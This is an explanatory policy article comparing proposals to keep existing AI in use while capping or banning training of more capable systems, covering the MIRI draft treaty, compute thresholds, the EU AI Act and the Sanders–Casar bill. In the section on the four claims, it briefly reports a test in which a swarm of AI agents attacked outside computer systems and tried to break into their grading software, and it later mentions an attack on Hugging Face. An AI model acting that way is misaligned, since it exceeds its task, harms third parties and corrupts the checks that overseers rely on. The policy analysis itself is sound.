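# Keeping Existing AI in Use While Restricting the Training of More Capable Systems

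## What it means to keep existing AI in use and restrict new training

General-purpose AI systems can write, program, tutor and analyse without a separate design for each task. One policy proposal would let people keep using existing systems, such as a chatbot in a school or a coding tool in an office, while governments or companies halt, cap or license the training of more capable ones. Some versions would apply the same limits to the research behind that training.

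The most detailed proposal for keeping existing AI in use while restricting new training is a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects AI far beyond human ability to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Campaigners, forecasters and the head of at least one AI company have proposed other versions, some of them much milder. All of these proposals rely on the fact that training a model and running it are separate activities.

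### How a chatbot is made and run

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, which together determine what the model does with any input. A computer sets the weights through training, rather than people writing them by hand. It runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

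Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and it learns to predict them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct calculation (reinforcement learning). This stage takes less computation but a lot of human labour. The company then builds a product around the finished model, with a chat window, filters for harmful requests, and perhaps software that lets the model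 browse the web or operate a computer.

Inference means running a trained model. When someone asks for a travel plan, the computer passes the request through the network to produce an answer, without changing the model's weights.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give similar estimates for two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same hypothetical model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run equals thirty billion such answers. A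 service that gives a billion answers a day does that much computation in a month, so total computation does not distinguish training from use. The difference is that training is one long, concentrated job on many linked chips, while use consists of many small, largely unrelated jobs.

In principle, then, separate rules can apply to the two. Pretraining comes before any release and depends on a mass of chips, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe it as particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing power and data. A finished model needs no further training to go on working. Its weights amount to a file, and the company can keep running that file for as long as it likes. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put off pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, its current models stayed available, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next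 frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far.)

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release to update their knowledge and fix faults without repeating the pretraining, and those updates change the weights. A rule against all training would therefore let the Deployed tier gradually go out of date, except for what a web search can supply, while a rule that allows updates would need some limit on what an update may add. A rule on pretraining alone would also leave other sources of progress unrestricted. Since January 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, where "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they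 answer.

Keeping some models in use is hardly a decision, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download.

### Three strengths of the same proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal would let people keep using the AI they have but bar anyone from training more capable systems until there is good reason to think them safe. Its advocates disagree about how strict the training restrictions should be.

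The campaign group PauseAI proposes the strictest version, a ban on general-purpose systems more powerful than today's until developers know how to make them safe. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, and so would most future models, since most models are small or serve one purpose. The ban would be awkward to apply because it is based on capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists.

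A cap on the size of training runs avoids that difficulty by limiting computation, which a developer can calculate in advance. The rule sets a compute threshold in FLOP, forbids any run above it, and allows smaller runs, perhaps under inspection. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and a run of fixed size yields a better model as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues combine their cap with restrictions on research. Their cap is also below the size of some runs that companies have already completed, so people could go on using models that nobody could lawfully train again.

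The mildest version is pacing, which means slowing down and setting conditions for each step. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed it in two essays. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies would continue training but take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei calls an outright stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

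These versions can also follow one another, with a halt leading to a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of its researchers, Lifland (2026), replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, development would resume, as slowly as the competition permitted. Their disagreement is largely about how long the alignment problem will take to solve, and neither has decisive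 evidence.

### The 2023 letter, and how far models have come since

The distinction between using existing AI and training more capable systems reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. They did not ask anyone to stop using AI, and they looked forward to an "AI summer", a long period in which developers would put existing systems to good use and society would have time to adapt.

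Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stated explicitly that the pause did not extend to systems already on the market. Some had objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. The letter itself quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. A halt, a cap and a slower pace had therefore all been proposed in writing within two weeks. By November 2023 the cap had a treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which likewise aimed to spread the benefits of safe systems around the world and hold back the most powerful ones until experts and policymakers are confident of handling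 them.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

Size alone is a poor measure of the change. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They also cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) draws on tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

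The models have also begun to speed up the development of their successors. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

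Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant extent, and so offered little to study. He thinks today's models would be worth the time. The proposal is worded as it was then, but it would now keep more capable models in use. If the laboratories had paused in 2023, the Deployed tier would have consisted of GPT-4 and weaker models. A halt in December 2026 would leave everyone with models that can act as agents, writing software or operating a computer with little supervision. Keeping existing models in use would therefore preserve more benefits than it would have in 2023, but also carry more risk.

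### The reasoning and the four claims it needs

The argument for keeping existing AI in use while restricting new training is that the gravest risks come from systems nobody has built yet, and much of the present benefit comes from systems companies have already released. If both premises are true, the policy keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the risk.

Scher and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that mass unemployment, cyberattacks and new biological weapons could be catastrophic, but that humanity would probably survive them. The graver danger is AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which they say does not exist. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues likewise judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but their evidence stopped before December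 2025. During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned but more capable might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, though he has a clear commercial interest in selling such models. It still places the serious danger in future systems, but much sooner than the premise first suggests.

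The second premise, that existing AI provides most of the benefit, is easier to grant if it means most of today's benefit. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote. Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025) adds that much benefit can still come from narrow models, which do one job, from systems that answer questions without acting, and even from general systems at human level. But Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if that depends on future models, a long halt would delay those cures until it ended. Scher and colleagues openly accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they cite many experts who put the risk at around that level. Amodei rejects this framing because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI. The choice between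 more careful development and a halt therefore depends on whether one thinks anyone yet knows how to build AI carefully enough.

Although the harm comes from use, the MIRI draft restricts training so that governments can act before the most dangerous models exist. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well, which is far more intrusive. The same is true of a model that can substantially automate AI research, since it could find methods that make up for the missing chips. The doubling of pace that METR estimates is well short of such automation, but it raises the question of whether some models now in use already need limits on what people may use them for.

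Even if both premises hold, the split works only if several other conditions are met. Lawmakers must be able to define which models and updates are restricted. The restrictions must then limit capability. They could fail to do so because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, or because released models get much better through post-training and cleverer use. Inspectors must also be able to check that chips supposedly serving users are not secretly training a new model.

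Enough parties must also accept the limit, including rival states, the companies it would hurt, and the voters who would have to want it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

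## How treaty drafts, bills and laws draw the line

A legislator who wants to protect existing AI and restrict new training has to choose what the rule applies to. It can apply to a use (allowing tutoring, for example), a model (banning possession of any above a set capability), a training run (banning any above a set size) or research (banning work on better training methods). The texts written so far differ, and most combine two or more of these. The choice settles many questions that campaign summaries leave open, including whether a school could lawfully keep using its current chatbot.

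### Why a rule cannot simply permit education

A list of approved uses is the most intuitive approach, and it works for products that do one job. A regulator can inspect software that reads X-rays, and nobody can get that software to write malware. A general-purpose model has no such limits. The same model that explains photosynthesis to a twelve-year-old also answers questions about growing pathogens, and a computer-security student has a good reason to ask for code that a criminal would also want. Permission for "education" therefore has to be checked one conversation at a time, which only the company running the model is in a position to do, and which nobody can do if the weights are public.

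Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from purpose and end up mostly overriding it. They propose three tiers of access. "AI for Learning" would be open to everyone, anonymously and with downloadable weights. "AI for Exploration" would serve researchers, developers and businesses, with registration and usage controls that tighten as capability rises. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, which would use them through a controlled interface that logs everything. A regulator would score each system on capability, autonomy, the seriousness of errors in its field, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest score would decide:

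tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

Suppose a company offers a frontier model to schools as a tutor. The model scores 1 for its declared use and 3 for its capability, so it lands in tier 3 and pupils cannot use it on the open terms of tier 1. Without this rule, any developer could get those terms for its strongest model by calling it a teaching aid. But the rule would also mean that most pupils lose the best chatbots they now use and get a smaller model instead. Toh and Jain argue that a small model delivers most of the teaching value with much less risk, but they cite no classroom trial for this. They want the limit built into the model because filters on downloadable weights are easy to remove. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computation.

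The EU's AI Act classes some educational uses of AI as high-risk. It lists software that evaluates students' learning or decides on their admission, because a mistake there can damage someone's prospects. The law therefore treats a chatbot differently when it marks an exam than when it helps with homework, even though the model is the same.

### The MIRI draft: training runs, and some research

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but chose to limit computation because it can be measured. Under their draft, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones without permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist would not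 cross the lower threshold by accident.

To get approval for training in the middle band, a developer must submit all its training code and data to an international technical body. It must also get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom may refuse. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized Portuguese-language model, for example, would need consent from both Washington and Beijing. Only training techniques on an approved list are lawful. The technical body can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

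The draft lets existing models keep running, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so governments cannot recall them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from improving them much. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights described earlier, this limit allows about 170 billion tokens of extra training, less than 2% of the 10 trillion used in its original training.

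The articles that define and impose this limit apply it to each run separately and set no cumulative limit, so a company could try to split one big upgrade into several lawful runs. Inspectors could refuse the later runs if each exceeded 10²² FLOP, but the company would not have to tell anyone about runs below that size. A regulator might reasonably treat a series of small runs as a single run, but the draft should settle the question.

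Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below the existing maximum. That treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. This agreement would set a similar limit, but it would let the parties keep existing models that exceed it and only bar them from building more.

The technical body could exempt particular activities, even from the 10²⁴ limit, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. The examples given are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Education is not among them, though the body's director could add anything that seemed safe. An AI tutor would fit the exemption badly because a model that follows a pupil's reasoning more closely, explains algebra more clearly and makes fewer mistakes is a better general-purpose model, whereas better driving software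 is of little use for anything except driving.

The draft's research restrictions cover work that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify such work as either Controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, or Banned research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Research for a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would be unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. A university could therefore have to drop part of its machine-learning syllabus even though it could keep using its existing chatbots.

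The research ban looks like the draft's provision most open to challenge in an American court. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. That law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. No court has finally settled whether such a rule is compatible with free speech. The best opportunity came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

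Under the draft, continued access to existing AI such as ChatGPT would also depend on whether the user's government joined the agreement and whether the monitoring of chips worked. Owners of clusters larger than 16 chips would have to keep them in a declared facility, and switch the chips off if inspectors could not establish what they were being used for. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to new AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could also bar them from using models remotely.

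The draft leaves running models largely alone because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running. That judgement looks dated now that METR has estimated that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that monitoring would get harder the longer an agreement took, but the draft has no worked-out scheme for sorting safe uses of a model from dangerous ones.

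The restrictions would end when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to address unemployment or the concentration of power first. This could take decades. The United States and China must both agree to any lasting change, so either could keep the limits in place by refusing.

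### The same number with a different effect

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti wrote in 2023 while at the AI company Conjecture, also sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would leave people with far less AI. Its Article II commits states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold, with no exception for systems that already exist. By MIRI's estimate, GPT-4 had already exceeded the threshold more than tenfold when Miotti wrote the draft, so any state that joined then would have had to take it away from its citizens. A state that joined now would have to withdraw most of the leading chatbots.

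Miotti expected the threshold to need lowering as methods improved, and provided for a conference at least once a year to review it. Under a ban on use, each reduction would outlaw some models that people already relied on, whereas lowering a limit on training would affect only future models. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI of any size and regulates systems from 10²¹ FLOP upwards, with audits and risk assessments among its examples of safeguards. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

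The European Union's threshold is ten times the MIRI limit and has a much milder effect. As Toh and Jain note, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it may go on training and selling. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These thresholds are evidence that lawmakers can base a rule on training computation and that companies can calculate it, though a ban would give companies a far stronger motive to understate the figure.

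Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* sets the training ban much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the two treaty drafts. It also limits the speed at which a model can run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100 chips deliver at full speed. The service imagined earlier, with a billion answers a day, would average around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2% of that limit. Aguirre includes the speed limit because a finished model becomes more powerful when it runs faster or in more copies, an issue the treaty drafts mostly leave aside. Below both caps, the rules would be stricter for systems that combine more of three traits: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tutor that only answers questions lacks autonomy, so it would avoid the strictest requirements.

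| Training computation | Text | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti's treaty | Regulation of development and use |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring of the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of an older model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training runs |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Miotti's treaty | Ban on development, possession and use |
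| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's proposal | Ban |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines the AI it forbids by its capabilities. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

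Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which it compares with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

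Taken alone, the pause resembles the proposal to keep existing AI in use and stop the training of more capable systems. It is much less demanding than the MIRI draft because it ends once an agency is running and has written its rules and review procedures, even if the alignment problem remains unsolved. The sponsors' summary gives no figure for "advanced", so a developer could not tell from it which systems the pause covers.

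The definition of superintelligence is less clear. In the summary, which the sponsors issued before the bill's text, it includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Cappelletti, whose agency received the bill before its introduction, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The summary's wording is much broader. Most researchers would call AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks artificial general intelligence, and someone could argue in good faith that companies are already selling it. The phrase "easily be modified" broadens the definition further by including whatever a model might do after a little fine-tuning or with better tools.

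Both versions have a second branch, for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Scher and colleagues' draft uses a similar test, defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and execute humanity's destruction. But it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence, so courts would not have to apply the test and an inspector would only have to count FLOP. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, narrows the concept differently. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a system must be able to act autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The bill would have the government assess such systems, so a loose definition would do less damage there than in a criminal statute.

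The most serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill is that it would ban models already in use, which are well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen raises it in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they described today's models as able to do both, which Schlangen argues would make those models illegal under it. The criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a company could not escape them by showing that it did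 not intend to break the law.

The doubling in the pace of AI research that METR estimates at Anthropic plausibly counts as "greatly accelerate", which the bill gives as an alternative to "automate". A defence lawyer could argue that it falls far short of "automate", which could mean doing all the research without people. The lawyer could also point to the bill's purpose, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives as stopping the construction of "machines humans cannot control". The hacking trait is harder to dispute than the acceleration trait. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' own announcement cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents.

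Schlangen's objection is therefore largely right about the strongest models on the market, but it does not apply to all of today's AI, although the headline suggests it does. A small model that helps children read has neither trait, and many older chatbots probably lack them too. But a model that has a trait keeps it however a customer uses the model. If a company's engineers use a model to speed up their research and a school uses the same model for history essays, the school's service depends on a system that the bill forbids.

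According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so presumably a model with a forbidden trait could sometimes be repaired and kept. That would require a way to remove a model's capability for research or hacking without ruining its ability to program, and the summary doesn't offer one. In an interview released in November, Casar also called a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) "a really important priority". But when asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it.

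Congress could solve most of the problem by applying the precursor clause only to systems trained after the act took effect and giving the department power over older ones that proved dangerous. Companies could still use models with the very traits that worry the sponsors, but anyone who wants to preserve access to today's most capable AI has to accept that.

### One tutoring chatbot under each text

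A hypothetical company offers schools a tutoring chatbot that runs on the model from the earlier example, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The company plans an upgrade. It also has a much stronger unreleased model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which its engineers use to write code and run experiments.

| Text | Tutor now in use | Its upgrade | Stronger unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Lawful | Free up to 10²² FLOP, by approval up to 10²³, unlawful beyond | Lawful if training ended before the agreement began |
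| Miotti's treaty | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Aguirre's proposal | Lawful, with some duties | Lawful, with some duties | Lawful, with heavier duties if it acts autonomously |
| EU AI Act | Lawful | Lawful, with extra duties if total training passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly outside the extra duties while it stays internal |
| Toh and Jain | Open to all pupils only if its capability is low | May move to a higher tier | Vetted users only; the company's own use is left open |
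| Sanders and Casar | Unlawful if the model has a precursor trait | Also on hold if it counts as advanced development | Unlawful if it has a precursor trait, even for internal use |

Under the MIRI draft, whether the company may upgrade the tutor depends on how much computation the training uses. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of new syllabus material would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the earlier rule of thumb, which sixteen H100 chips could finish in about ten hours, and the company would need no permission. Training on 50 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²² FLOP and need the inspectors' consent. At 200 billion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the upgrade would be illegal. The company could instead train a new tutor from scratch with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what the old one took. The draft would therefore allow ordinary maintenance but not a new generation of the product.

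The unreleased model shows that the idea of keeping "deployed" AI is ambiguous. Campaigners usually mean models that the public can use, while the MIRI draft goes by the date of training, whether or not the model has been released. If the company finished its stronger model the day before the agreement took effect, it could keep the model, run it, and add up to 10²³ FLOP of further training with approval. It could not lawfully use the model for Banned research, but inspectors would find that much harder to detect than a new training run. If the model was still being trained when the agreement took effect, the company would have to stop, but the last saved copy would arguably count as an existing model that it could keep using. A published starting date would therefore give every developer a reason to train as much as possible beforehand.

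The EU's AI Act leaves a different gap, because it mainly covers models that a company places on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. A model used only by the developer's own staff can therefore carry fewer obligations than the models on sale, even if it is more capable than any of them. Toh and Jain leave a similar gap, because their tiers govern who outside the developer may have a capability. They restrict the developer itself through a separate safety ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

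Unreleased models matter to the argument for restricting training because the acceleration that METR measured happened inside a company, where staff use AI to build its successors. A law that covered only public products could leave that process untouched. The Sanders–Casar bill is better than its rivals on this point. According to Reason, its prohibition explicitly covers possession and internal deployment, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model unreleased. Miotti's treaty also covers possession, but it would ban the public's chatbots along with the company's private model. A statute could treat the two differently by exempting models already on public sale at a fixed date and applying the stricter rule to every model a developer had not released.

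## Whether a limit on training holds capability down

Computation is a proxy for capability, so a compute threshold works only while the two stay closely linked. They are closely linked within one generation of models, and companies routinely forecast the result of a large training run from several small ones. The link weakens over a few years as methods improve.

### What a given amount of computation buys

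The earlier rule of thumb for pretraining, about six operations per weight per token, can be written as a formula:

C = 6ND

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs

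6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is where the MIRI draft would ban new training runs. MIRI puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars.

Developers can train models of different sizes with the same compute budget. The same 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens, and this smaller model would cost a tenth as much to run. The formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes additional computation because the model has to generate attempts before they can be rewarded.

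More computation lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to many training runs in 2022. It gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with C FLOP:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 stands for the part of text that no model could predict, such as the name a novelist will give a new character. The formula gives a loss of 2.12 at 10²² FLOP, 1.90 at 10²⁴ and 1.80 at 10²⁶. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.21 and the second by only 0.10, so each improvement takes far more compute than the last.

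MIRI points out that a difference of 0.10 is meaningless until someone ties it to real abilities, and that benchmarks often match real work poorly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six ways to predict how AI agents will score on benchmarks, some of them directly from training computation or release date. With a good forecast of this kind, a regulator would know roughly how the next model will do on a known test, but not the number of training FLOP at which a model could automate AI research or escape control. MIRI says that nobody knows that number, so it sets its cap well below the present frontier.

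### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

The scaling law assumes that methods and data stay the same, but developers find better network designs, filter their data more carefully, and train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). Distillation complicates a policy that keeps existing AI in use, because a strong model that everyone may still run can generate training data for a new model that stays under the cap.

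MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If a capability needs C FLOP now, the law allows a smaller amount K, and methods improve by a factor g each year, the capability comes within the cap after

t = ln(C / K) / ln g years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years. Gundlach and colleagues take a yearly factor of 2.8 from the same research, which gives about 4.5 years.

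That research covers language models up to 2023, and MIRI says that the trend in more recent data looks much faster. The calculation can be roughly updated with METR's estimate that, in October 2026, Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If the doubling applied fully to algorithms, the yearly factor would be 3² = 9 and the wait would fall to 2.1 years. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, give waits of 3.2 and 1.4 years. Under a cap, the wait would probably be longer than these figures, because METR was estimating the overall progress of a company that could run large experiments freely.

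机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. This includes models that advanced the frontier. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so the size of these runs grew less than tenfold while AI went from chatbots to agents that work for hours on their own. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the company credits rapid algorithmic progress. Most of these models would have fallen below the thresholds of both the American reporting rule of 2023, set at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Aguirre's proposed ban, set at 10²⁷. However, McCandlish's figure is for single training runs and leaves out the experiments that led up to them.

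A treaty's training limit would also restrict capability less by the time it took effect than when it was proposed. MIRI expects its agreement to take effect one or two years after the proposal. If training efficiency triples each year, then after 15 months a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much compute.

How much this improvement matters depends on the aim of the cap. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, so it can tolerate some improvement under the cap, as long as capability stays below the dangerous level. A government that mainly feared unemployment would need a much lower cap, because even modest improvements to current models could put people out of work.

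### Whether the limit has to cover research

A regulator could lower the cap each year to keep pace with better methods. If those methods improved training efficiency threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after 4.2 years, which is about a week's work for sixteen H100 chips. After 8.4 years it would be 10²⁰, or a little over a day's work for one chip. Inspectors cannot realistically check every university laboratory and small company that owns an H100, though they can find a data centre with thousands of them.

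MIRI therefore wants to slow progress in the methods themselves. The draft's list of approved training techniques would probably contain only algorithms that existed before the agreement. MIRI admits that this is still a gamble. The plan assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with anything secret research later produces.

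The case against restricting research draws on *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power, and describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up. If he is right, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research, and the threefold rate would overstate how quickly the cap loosens.

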